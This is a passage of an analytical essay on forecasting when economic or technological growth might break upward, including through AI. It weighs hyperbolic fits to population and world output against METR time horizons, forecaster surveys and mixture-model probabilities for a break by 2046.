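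Erdil checked his date against computing power. He assumed that AI will at first need at least as much computing power to do remote work as the brains of the people who do it now. At 10^15 operations per second per brain, all human brains together perform about 8 × 10^24. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10^21, or one two-thousandth of that. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, $10 trillion a year would buy around 10^26 operations per second in 20 years, about ten times the human total. This result agrees with his median, but it depends on a rough guess about the brain's computing power and on AI being no more efficient than brains.

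### How the metric decides the date

These forecasts disagree partly because there is no agreed unit of AI capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, contrasts capability with temperature. Each extra degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but each extra point on an AI test doesn't always represent the same improvement. Without a scale that has equal units, claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall" may only describe the test.

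Under METR's method, for example, if a model's odds of success are inversely proportional to task length and its horizon quadruples three times, from half an hour to 32 hours, its success rate on two-hour tasks goes from 20% to 50%, 80% and then 94%. The same progress would look like exponential growth on a plot of the horizon and like an S-curve about to level off on a plot of the success rate.

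In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen (2026) half-jokingly took the choice of metric to an extreme. He fitted a hyperbola to each of five series: scores on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam for language models), the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the gaps between major model releases, the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot, and the number of AI papers about "emergent" behaviour. For each series, he tried many blow-up dates, looking for one that fitted better than the dates on either side.

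Only the paper count had a best-fitting date, which fell on a Tuesday in 2034. For the other four series, the fit kept improving as the date moved further away, because a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a very distant date looks like a straight line. When he left out the paper count, the best date moved to the edge of his search range. Leaving out any other series did not change the date. After a reader found errors in three of the exam scores, he corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond.

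Pedersen concluded, not entirely seriously, that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them accelerates. But most of the other series had little chance of pointing to a date. An exam score and a share of code can't go above 100%, and the Copilot series had only two data points, which a hyperbola of this kind can fit perfectly. He also fitted the logarithm of the amount of text a dollar buys, so the straight line he found means that the amount was growing exponentially.

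## Why forecasts fail near the predicted transition

Von Foerster's curve for world population reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, five weeks from now. His formula implies that the world should already hold about 1.7 trillion people, but the World Bank's figure for 2023 was 8.06 billion. The forecast failed, although for more than a decade after 1960 population grew faster than the formula implied.

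### How the date moved away

The rule T = t₂ + n·(t₂ − t₁) gives a blow-up date from the years t₁ and t₂ in which population reached n billion and n + 1 billion. The dates for the second and third billions gave 2026. Johansen and Sornette list the years for the fourth through sixth billions, and the United Nations dates the seventh to 2011 and the eighth to 2022.

| Year | Population (billions) | On the 1960 formula (billions) | Date from the latest two billions | Years still to go |
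|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 | 2026 | 66 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.5 | 2016 | 42 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 | 2039 | 52 |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.6 | 2059 | 60 |
| 2011 | 7 | 11.6 | 2083 | 72 |
| 2022 | 8 | 37 | 2099 | 77 |

World population took only 14 years to grow from three to four billion, which brought the predicted date forward to 2016. Anyone who checked the forecast in 1974 would have found population about 14% above the curve and concluded that doomsday was coming early. Since then, each additional billion has moved the date 16 to 24 years later.

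The forecast's failure was visible in the growth rate before it was visible in the population total. Growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968, when the formula implied 1.7%. Between 1974 and 1987, population grew by about 1.7% a year, while the formula implied 2.2%. But population had built up enough of a lead to stay above the formula's curve until some time in the 1990s. *End of the world in 2026?*, a short explainer that plots the formula against later data, shows the two diverging around 2000. On such a chart, the forecast would have seemed accurate for about 30 years after growth peaked.

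The speed at which the predicted date recedes also shows what kind of growth has replaced the hyperbola. If population still followed the curve, any two billion-person milestones would give the same date. If it grew by a constant percentage, the date would stay the same number of years away, receding by one year every year. If it grew by a constant number of people, the date would recede by two years every year. Between 1987 and 2022, the date receded by 60 years, or about 1.7 years every year, which is close to the rate for a constant number of people.

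Output has followed the same pattern. The next table gives the transition date predicted from each decade's average growth rate, found by adding 1/(B × growth rate) years to the middle of the decade. B is 0.55, the exponent fitted to GWP since 10,000 BCE.

| Period | Average GWP growth | Implied blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 5.0% | 2001 |
| 1970s | 3.8% | 2023 |
| 1980s | 3.1% | 2044 |
| 1990s | 3.1% | 2054 |
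| 2000s | 3.9% | 2052 |
| 2010s | 3.6% | 2065 |
| Mid-2020s | about 3% | 2087 |

Like population, output ran ahead of its curve before it fell behind. In the 1960s it grew more than twice as fast as the fitted curve implied for an economy of that size. The predicted date kept moving later until the 2000s, when China and other poorer countries were catching up quickly.

### Far from the date and close to it

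When the blow-up date is far away, small errors in the inputs change the forecast a lot, even if the equation is right. With the exponent B at 0.55, growth of 2.5% a year puts the blow-up 73 years away, and growth of 3.5% puts it 52 years away. That 21-year difference is longer than the time from now to 2046, and average growth has differed by nearly one percentage point between decades since 1980. At 3% growth, raising B from 0.5 to 0.6, or from one standard error below the estimate to one above, shortens the wait from 67 years to 56.

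These errors should shrink as the predicted date approaches. At 20% growth the wait would be nine years, and an error of half a percentage point in the growth rate would change it by less than three months. But the forecast becomes this precise only after most of the acceleration it predicts has happened. On this curve, an economy growing at 20% a year is about 31 times the size of today's, and nobody has tested the equation on an economy that large.

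Johansen and Sornette expected random disturbances to matter less as the predicted date approached, because the disturbances would stay about the same size while growth became enormous. Their best fit to the Dow Jones index did get closer to the data towards the end of the series. They extended the curve and got an index of 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, but warned against trusting it close to the singularity.

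The Dow first closed above 40,000 in May 2024. An error of about four years is respectable for a forecast made in 2000. The later part of the forecast did much worse, since the index ended 2024 at about 42,500 and would have had to more than double within two years to match it. So a curve can give decent forecasts for two decades and still be badly wrong about the few years when it turns steeply upwards.

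### What stops the curve

Roodman treats an infinity as a sign that a model is being used outside the range where it is accurate. Newton's equations work for cars and planets but fail near the speed of light, where something they leave out starts to matter. Growth equations leave out several things that could matter in the same way.

One reason forecasts fail near the predicted transition is that progress comes in steps. Roodman gives the example of an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every input grows by the amount of output. The inputs go from 1 to 2 to 6, and output goes from 1 to 4 to 36. Two more generations take output to 1,764 and then to about 3.3 million. Output soon becomes absurdly large, but it is always finite. If the inputs grew continuously by the same rule, so that dF/dt =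 F² for an input of size F, output would reach infinity after exactly one generation. The stepwise economy's output would be only 4 at that point.

Continuous growth models assume that innovation consists of infinitely many tiny improvements that reach everyone at once. Real inventions take time to spread. A lag of a few years hardly matters when output doubles once in a thousand years, but it matters a great deal when the model predicts that output will double every year.

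*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* makes a similar point with a model in which new things come from combining existing ones. If time runs continuously, the number of inventions reaches infinity at a definite date. If time moves in steps, it never does. Fitted to the milestones that Modis listed and Kurzweil used, the continuous version ends in 2058, give or take 18 years. The stepwise version puts the next milestones in about 2045 and 2065, and so passes straight through the supposed end of the series. (The paper calls the 2065 date purely speculative.)

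The version with steps no longer reaches infinity, but growth in it still accelerates, with the gaps between milestones shrinking from 45 years to 30 and then 20. It can't explain why population growth slowed.

Finite resources could make a forecast fail near the predicted transition. In one of Roodman's simulations, natural resources start out plentiful and sunlight slowly adds to them, while economic activity uses them up. For most of the simulated history, the resources speed up growth and bring the economic explosion forward by a thousand years. Then the economy grows large enough to use them faster than sunlight replaces them, and output collapses. Someone who studied only the output figures from before the peak could not predict the collapse.

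Roodman hopes this scenario is unrealistic, partly because the people in it never change their behaviour. They can't switch to cleaner energy or use less as supplies run down. Changed behaviour can also end a trend long before resources run out. The demographic transition ended the acceleration of population growth in this way, and the 1960 equation did not allow for it.

A neglected variable can also speed growth up. Yakovenko fitted world population from 10,000 BCE to 1700 with one accelerating curve and got a blow-up date of 3130. The data from 1700 to 2000 fit a faster curve, which blows up in 2030. He attributes the change to the industrial revolution and the large-scale use of fossil fuels. If he is right, one new source of energy brought the date forward by 1,100 years, and the earlier population figures showed no sign of it.

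Advanced AI might be another such variable, and Roodman considers it the most plausible route to another economic explosion. Growth could therefore accelerate again, but because the curve has stalled, the case for expecting this has to come from evidence about AI.

### Whether the transition has already begun

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth was slowing when they predicted a singularity in 2052. They argued that in nature, friction and the finite size of a system always round off a singularity. Their example is a coin spinning to rest on a table. In the ideal equations, the coin turns faster and faster and completes infinitely many turns in a finite time. Air and contact with the table stop a real coin shortly before then, so it still comes to rest at about the predicted time.

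By their dating, population growth peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the predicted singularity. They described this gap as only 4% of the 2,000 years they studied, and concluded that humanity had already entered the transition to a new regime.

The 4% figure understates the rounding-off. Population was below 4 billion in 1970, and all of the curve's growth beyond that level came in its final 80 years. When Johansen and Sornette published their forecast in 2001, the predicted singularity was only 51 years away, so the rounding-off had already started.

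The idea is also hard to test. A physicist can measure the friction on a coin and work out when it should start to dominate the motion, but Johansen and Sornette had no such estimate for population. A peak either 10 or 150 years before the singularity would have fitted their account. A forecaster can always keep the predicted date by describing a slowdown as rounding-off.

If the account is right, however, it probably applies to output as well. GWP growth also peaked in the 1960s, about 80 years before the 2047 date from Roodman's model. The transition would then take most of a century and already be more than half over. A date in the 2040s would no longer be a reason to expect a sudden break then.

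### Four readings of the same date

Writers who accept that a hyperbola fits the past still disagree about what its end date means.

| Reading | Main proponent | Date | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Kurzweil | 2045 | Technology advances many times faster |
| Change of regime | Johansen and Sornette | 2042–2062 | The present kind of growth ends |
| Slowdown | Korotayev | 2027–2029 | Change keeps slowing for a long time |
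| Population peak | Yakovenko | 2030 | World population starts to fall |

Kurzweil takes the acceleration more or less literally. Korotayev, who rejects this view, describes it as predicting that technological growth will speed up by several orders of magnitude. The hyperbola Korotayev fitted to the milestones Kurzweil used would support that prediction if the curve still held. It gives a rate of 2.05/(2029 − t) milestones a year, which was about one every 17 years in 1995 and is nearly one a year now. This implies five or six milestones since 1995, each about as important as the industrial revolution. A generous count of recent AI developments might include two or three. An explosion could still happen by 2045, but this curve is no longer good evidence for one.

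A change of regime is a much weaker claim. Johansen and Sornette expected the present era to end irreversibly, and they thought familiar kinds of innovation could not prevent this because those innovations drive the curve towards its singularity. But the outcomes they considered range from a severe recession on a damaged planet to a society that values knowledge and art above material wealth. They also suggested that people might colonise other planets and start a new acceleration that leads to another singularity centuries later. So many outcomes would count as a change of regime that the prediction is almost certain to come true and gives very little guidance.

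The slowdown Korotayev describes is more specific and better supported. He dates its start to 1973 for both population and output, and thinks technological and social change have begun to slow as well.

Korotayev's argument from population to everything else is weaker. Fewer births needn't make inventions rarer, at least not immediately, and large changes could still happen during a slowdown. He quotes David LePoire, who thinks history is near the midpoint of an S-curve, with only half the discoveries made. LePoire counts three major phases so far (life, humans and technological civilisation) and expects three more, beginning with advanced biotechnology and closer links between people and computers.

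*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* argues against inferring a slowdown from the end date, because the equations contain no limiting factors and so can't show when one will take effect. Korotayev, for example, identified the 1973 turn from population and output figures, while the end dates of his curves were more than fifty years later.

### A population peak in 2030

Yakovenko's reading is the easiest to test, because he replaced the infinity with a definite number. He changed the hyperbola to

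N = C/√((T − t)² + τ²)

With T = 2030, C = 263 billion and τ = 32 years, the extra term τ² makes little difference a few centuries before 2030. Near 2030, it stops the denominator from reaching zero, so population peaks at C/τ, or about 8.2 billion. It then falls to about 5.8 billion by 2062. (He fitted a slightly more complicated version, which behaves in much the same way near the peak.)

Yakovenko compares this failure with electrical measurements on certain crystals, where a quantity that should become infinite at a critical temperature rises to a finite peak instead. For population, he suggests that the human lifespan sets the limit. On a hyperbola with k = 1, the time population needs to grow about 2.7-fold at its current rate equals the number of years left before the curve becomes infinite. He argues that growth can't keep accelerating once that time is shorter than a human life.

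His curve follows the population figures closely from 1700 to 2023 but gets the growth rate wrong. It puts peak growth at about 1.6% a year in the late 1990s, when growth actually peaked at 2.1% some thirty years earlier. At 2.1% a year, population would grow 2.7-fold in about 48 years, well below his curve's minimum of 64 years.

The predicted peak also looks too early and a little too low. Between 2020 and 2023 the world added about 75 million people a year. If that rate has continued, population passed the predicted maximum of 8.23 billion in late 2025, and yearly growth would have to fall to zero by 2030 to match the predicted date. The main scenario in the United Nations' 2024 projections has population peaking in the mid-2080s, though some published low scenarios are closer to the prediction.

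In February 2026, Yakovenko was still presenting the 2030 forecast on a web page about his research, *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*. He allows that the decline might come a decade or two later, and says this would not change his main findings. Such a delay would be small on the scale of human history, but it would make the forecast much less useful to anyone who needs a date.

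The 2030 date also depends on how he removed the infinity. His formula always gives a smaller population than the hyperbola, so for the formula to fit the data, the hyperbola has to run slightly above them, which favours an early end date. With 2040 or 2050, he could fit the population figures up to 2000 but not the later ones. That poor fit is a reason to prefer 2030 only if the formula is right.

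Sergei Kapitza, a Russian physicist, had smoothed the same hyperbola differently. In his version, the number of people added each year peaks at the critical date, while population keeps rising and eventually levels off. He first dated that peak to about 2007, then moved it to 2000 after it had happened. Yakovenko rejects this version because the straight part of the population record points to 2030, not 2000.

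### Why earlier data can't settle it

Before the transition, these curves are nearly the same. Suppose one forecaster in 1960 predicts a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030, and another predicts Yakovenko's curve, which peaks that year. If both use the same value of C, their curves differ very little until the second half of the 20th century.

| Year | How far the peaked curve lies below the hyperbola |
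|---|---|
| 1830 | 1% |
| 1950 | 7% |
| 1998 | 29% |
| 2030 | infinitely far |

The 7% gap in 1950 is about the same size as the typical error in von Foerster's fit, so no one using the best data available in 1960 could have distinguished a population heading for infinity from one that would never reach 9 billion. A slightly different value of C would have hidden even that gap.

Better statistics wouldn't have helped much, because the extra term has a visible effect only when the time left is not much longer than τ, and nobody can estimate τ before then. The same is true of a resource limit or a fall in birth rates. Forecasters can use the data to detect a transition that has begun, but not to predict when it will start.

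Population figures since 2000 are clearly incompatible with an explosion in 2026 or 2030, but they don't show whether population will fall or level off. Two versions of Yakovenko's formula follow the same rise but differ after the peak. In one, population shrinks towards zero, while in the other it settles at about 0.44 billion, roughly the world population of 1500.

A forecaster can't tell from the end date alone whether growth will explode or slow down. That takes evidence about causes, such as how many children people want, how much energy is available, or whether machines can do research. Once the forecaster has that evidence, the end date adds little.

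### Signs that a fit has left its valid range

The simplest check is to refit the curve several times, leaving out a few more years of recent data each time. If the predicted date recedes by about a year for every year of data added, it only restates the growth rate. The population curve had failed this test by 1987 at the latest. In 1974, a forecaster would also have needed the growth rates to detect the failure.

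Another check is to compare the growth rate that the fit implies today with the actual rate. A hyperbola's current growth rate is 1/(B × years left). The table applies this check to two fits from *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* and one from *End of the world in 2026?*, which found that a curve ending in 2100 with k = 1.17 also looks reasonably good.

| Fit | Blow-up date | Growth implied at the end of the data | Actual growth |
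|---|---|---|---|
| World GDP to 2018 | 2048 | 7.2% | about 3% |
| Population to 2020 | 2084 | 1.6% | about 1% |
| Population, adjusted by eye | 2100 | 1.5% | about 0.9% |

All three imply growth at least 50% higher than the real figure. The stated errors, only ±0.4 years for GDP and ±0.6 years for population, do not reflect this. These fits forced the curve through the last data point and fixed the exponent in advance, so little was left to vary.

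*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* reports that its GDP curve agrees well with actual growth. It calculates the curve's growth rate as about 3.6% a year, but omits a factor of two between the growth equation and its solution. With B = 0.5 and 27.7 years left, the curve grows at 7.2% a year.

A breakdown in a related trend can also be a warning. Yakovenko found that between 1700 and 2000, carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose by about 18 parts per million for every extra billion people. After 2000 the rise per extra billion was larger, because population growth slowed while carbon dioxide kept building up. If one feedback drives two quantities and they stop moving together, the feedback has probably changed.

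The economy may also be unable to change as fast as the curve requires. With B = 0.55 and ten years left, output would have to double in a little over three years, which is less time than it usually takes to plan and build one large power station. The measurements may fail as well, as happened when AI models became too capable for the tasks METR used to test them.

By most of these checks, the GWP curve left its valid range around 1980, when growth fell below the rate the curve implied for an economy of that size. The same checks would be slow to detect a recovery. If the world economy started accelerating again tomorrow, from 3% growth with B = 0.55, growth would reach only about 3.6% after ten years. That was the average for the 2010s, so nobody could detect the acceleration from GWP figures alone.

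## Combining the forecasts into a probability for the next twenty years

The table gives a main date from each approach. Averaging the fitted dates would give a misleading forecast because many of them come from the same data.

| Forecast | Curve | Last data point | Date | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, population | Hyperbola | 1958 | 2026 | Population estimates |
| Yakovenko, population since 1700 | Hyperbola | 2000 | 2030 | Population estimates |
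| Johansen and Sornette, population | Hyperbola with waves | 1998 | 2056 | Population estimates |
| Roodman, GWP | Hyperbola with shocks | 2019 | 2047 | Mostly population before 1500 |
| Hanson, world output | Growth phases | About 2000 | 2067 | Mostly population before 1500 |
| Korotayev, Panov's milestones | Hyperbola | 1991 | 2027 | List of events |
| Korotayev, Modis's milestones | Hyperbola | 1995 | 2029 | List of events |
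| Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, technology | Hyperbola | 1995, plus four forecast phases | 2106 | List of events |
| METR's time horizon, to a work-year | Exponential | 2026 | 2028 | AI tests |
| Nvidia's revenue, to world pay for remote work | Slowing exponential | 2026 | 2042 | AI spending |

Six of the ten dates fall by 2046, but they rest on only about three bodies of evidence, so they don't imply a 60% chance of a break by then. The top five rows all depend on estimates of past population, the next three on somebody's choice of important events, and the last two on the same AI boom. Von Foerster's date is also about to fail, and Yakovenko takes his to be a peak in population.

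The five population-based forecasts share evidence, but their dates are spread over 41 years, mostly because the forecasters chose different curves and ended their data in different years. When two of these dates agree, it may only be because the forecasters made similar choices.

### Turchin's average of 2030

Turchin argued that hyperbolic forecasts all converge around 2030. His table lists four forecasts, by von Foerster, Panov, Schmidhuber, and the writer Vernor Vinge. He gives updated dates for three of them, and those dates average 2030.

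| Forecaster | Original date | Turchin's updated date |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster (1960) | 2026 | none |
| Vinge (1993) | 2005–2030 | 2030 |
| Panov | 2004 | 2024 |
| Schmidhuber (2006) | 2040 | 2036 |

Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and Turchin used the later year, so that date wasn't fitted to a curve. The other two dates were, but they are 12 years apart and one has already passed. Turchin calls the forecasts independent, but also says that Schmidhuber used data similar to Panov's.

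The value of an average depends on how far the errors are shared. If σ is the typical error of one forecast, n the number of forecasts, and ρ the correlation between their errors, the typical error of the average is

**σ·√((1 + (n − 1)·ρ)/n)**

Suppose each forecast typically misses by 15 years. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, the average of three forecasts misses by about 9 years. If ρ is 0.8, the average misses by about 14 years, and adding a hundred more forecasts of the same kind would reduce that to a little over 13. Nobody has measured ρ for these forecasts, but it must be high for forecasts based on two lists of milestones that might both favour recent events.

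Forecasts based on different methods have the same problem. Muehlhauser noticed in 2016 that extrapolations of computer hardware agreed closely with expert opinion, but he suspected that well-known hardware extrapolations from Hans Moravec and Kurzweil had influenced the experts. He also found that about 70% of the individual AI forecasts he looked at came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

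### Turning the dates into a probability

A better method is to ask what chance each type of model gives to a break by 2046, then weight the models by how far one trusts them:

**P = w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + w₃·p₃**

Here each p is the probability of a break under one model, and the weights w add up to 1. The mixture needs a model in which nothing changes. Otherwise every model in it predicts a break sooner or later, and the forecaster has assumed part of the answer.

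The example below uses three chances, all of them assumptions:

- 50% for an accelerating curve, since Roodman's median blow-up date is 2047
- 10% for a waiting-time model, a little above the 7% from Erdil's formula
- 2% for steady growth, which leaves some room for a surprise

| Weight on accelerating curve | Weight on waiting times | Weight on steady growth | Chance of a break by 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
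| 0% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 21% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 33% |

The result depends largely on the weights. The accelerating curve contributes about four-fifths of the 21% and nine-tenths of the 33%. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from waiting times to the curve raises the result by four points, while raising the chance under steady growth from 2% to 4% adds less than one.

One way to choose the weights is to start with equal ones and adjust them for how well each model predicted recent growth. Suppose the growth record since 1980 is five times as likely under each of the other two models as under the accelerating curve. The weights then become 1/11 for the accelerating curve and 5/11 for each of the others, and the chance of a break falls from 21% to 10%.

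The factor of five is another assumption. A formal test on yearly data would probably penalise Roodman's model far more, but largely because the model overstates how much growth varies from year to year. That flaw has little bearing on whether growth will accelerate. A forecaster could instead keep equal weights and use Davidson's version of the model, which starts from actual growth and reaches 30% growth in about 2075. If that version gives, say, a 15% chance by 2046, the mixture gives 9%.

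The waiting-time figure is uncertain too. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes an Open Philanthropy report that estimates the wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI) using almost no information about AI itself. The report builds on the problem of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow from the number of times it has risen before. In the simplest version, after N years of failure, the chance of success within the next n years is

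n/(N + n + 1)

Counting from 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, this gives 20/91, or about 22%, for the next twenty years. The report's best guesses in 2021 were lower, at 8% by 2036 and 13% by 2060, which suggests about 10% by 2046.

Turchin tried a similar rule from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, which gives an effort an even chance of continuing for at least as long as it has already lasted. He counted 67 years of AI research up to 2018 and got a median of 2085. The same calculation today gives 2101, because the date moves two years later for every year without success. When Turchin counted research effort instead of years, allowing for a tenfold increase in the number of researchers, the median moved sixty years earlier, to 2025.

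### From a break in growth to a break caused by AI

The mixture gives the chance that growth breaks upwards, whatever the cause. To get the chance that AI causes the break, the forecaster has to multiply that figure by AI's share of the possible causes. With Erdil's 65% for that share, the 21% becomes 13% and the 33% becomes 22%.

Erdil's figure was for a break within about a hundred years. AI should have a larger share of the breaks that could happen by 2046, because it already exists and is attracting enormous investment. A share of 90% would give probabilities of 19% and 30%. This discount matters less than the weights.

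AI could also become very capable without causing a break by 2046. In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AGI would spread through society in less than three years, and a 50% chance that it would do so in less than ten. If AGI arrived in 2040, these figures would imply a little over a one-in-three chance that it had spread by 2046. Forecasts of AI capability therefore need to be lowered to account for slow adoption before they are compared with forecasts of growth.

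### What forecasters expected in 2026

Surveys and forecasting platforms collect people's predicted dates directly. Most are for when AI will reach a particular level of capability, and that level varies a lot between forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The report's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

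AI Impacts surveys researchers about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. It published its fourth survey in September, but the 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024, according to the Hungarian press report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
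| Expert panel | AGI, by the panel's definition | 50% by 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | The same | 50% by 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| AI researchers | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 |
| Metaculus users | A "first general AI system" | October 2032 |

The Metaculus date is from the platform's list of AGI questions in July 2026. For "weakly general AI", the same list gave August 2028.

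The panel's dates need adjusting because they apply only if AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave that an 80% chance (strictly, the chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists by then). If it does arrive, the panel's dates give a 25% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050, which suggests about 41% by 2046. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly 33%. The match with the more optimistic mixture above is a coincidence, because that mixture is about economic growth and its weights were invented.

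The researchers' two dates are 56 years apart, although machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job. Karnofsky noticed a similar problem in the 2016 survey, where the dates were 2061 and about 2138. Researchers in that survey also didn't expect AI to automate AI research until about 2104. He concluded that the respondents hadn't thought very hard about the questions. The new survey also had a response rate of only 10%, and it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

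The institute also asked a question closer to the definition of transformative AI, which was how important AI will be by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale. The scale puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, for a total of 35% for an impact at least comparable to agriculture. Superforecasters put that total at about 32%.

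These figures are surprisingly high next to the AGI forecasts, which imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some panelists may think that AI could transform society without meeting the strict definition of AGI used in those forecasts. The 35% is also a mean, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas the 20% comes from medians.

Conversely, Sempere (2023) argued in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* that AI might meet any given definition of AGI without changing the world very much, even if it would have looked like magic to earlier generations. A small survey of 103 AI researchers in early October, covered in Playtech's Romanian press report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), offers some support for this. About 22% said that AGI already exists, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least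 as well as a well-trained person. If they are right, AGI in that sense has so far been compatible with world growth of about 3%.

### How the forecasts have moved

AI forecasts have moved earlier since 2016, when Muehlhauser complained that they kept moving later. AI Impacts' date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. Metaculus gave a 50% chance by 2045 when Turchin checked in 2021. Within nine months, the institute's panel also raised its average expected level of AI impact by 2040, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

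If forecasters used all the available evidence, nobody should be able to predict which way they would revise their dates. Several revisions in the same direction suggest that they have been reacting too slowly to new evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

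The panel's forecasts show the same problem. In the spring, experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

This is a good reason to expect the survey dates for AI capability to keep moving earlier, but a weaker reason to expect faster economic growth, because AI capability rose quickly over the same period while GWP growth barely changed.

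### Trends for background, AI for timing

Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* divides its evidence into two groups. The first provides the probability estimates, which come from surveys of AI researchers and from a comparison between the computing needed to train AI and the computing done by the human brain. The second concerns the burden of proof, or how strong an argument for transformative AI has to be before anyone should take it seriously. Economic history belongs to this second group, and Karnofsky doesn't use long-run trends to date the transition.

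The economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, but over the longer record its growth has changed enormously. Karnofsky therefore thinks that ordinary evidence about AI should be enough to make a forecast credible, and he relies on that evidence for the date. Many people's first reaction to such forecasts is that they are too wild. He thinks this reaction usually depends on a simple view of the world, in this case that growth of 30% or 100% must be nearly impossible because the last two centuries had nothing like it.

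He does give the simple view some weight. He is especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 because there is no acceleration today. In 2021 he put the probability at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside check written for a contest, found these numbers reasonable given the reports he relied on. This endorsement is limited because his own organisation produced many of those reports. Most had outside reviewers. Roodman's report on long-run growth did not, but Davidson's reviewed report covers much of the same material.

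A critic could argue for giving the trends no weight at all because the curve's early data are weak and its recent record is poor. Roodman himself wrote that readers should take his projection loosely, as "merely adding plausibility to an upswing in the next century". The critic could add that the industrial revolution already shows that growth can change, without any need for a fitted curve.

Muehlhauser cites a large review of past technology forecasts, which found that extrapolating measured trends usually worked better than asking experts. But those forecasts were about particular technologies, and he still gave very little weight to hardware trends as a guide to AI, because they tracked a narrow measure of computing power and forecasters seemed to guess how much extra time the software would need. A growth forecast has a similar gap, because the curve doesn't show when AI will be able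 to replace human researchers.

The trends can still distort the forecast even if the forecaster uses them only as background. Suppose the evidence from AI is four times as likely if a break is coming by 2046 as if it isn't. The forecaster then multiplies the starting odds by four.

| Starting model or mixture | Chance before AI evidence | Chance after AI evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth only | 2% | 8% |
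| Waiting times and steady growth | 6% | 20% |
| The same, with a 1/11 weight on the accelerating curve | 10% | 31% |
| All three models equally | 21% | 51% |

The same AI evidence leads to different conclusions depending on the background. Most of the gap between 20% and 51% comes from how much the forecaster trusts the accelerating curve, even though nobody in this example uses its date as a forecast. A low weight on the curve seems right given its record since 1980. The forecaster must also avoid counting AI progress twice, for example by multiplying in a survey result after already using the progress that the respondents had seen.
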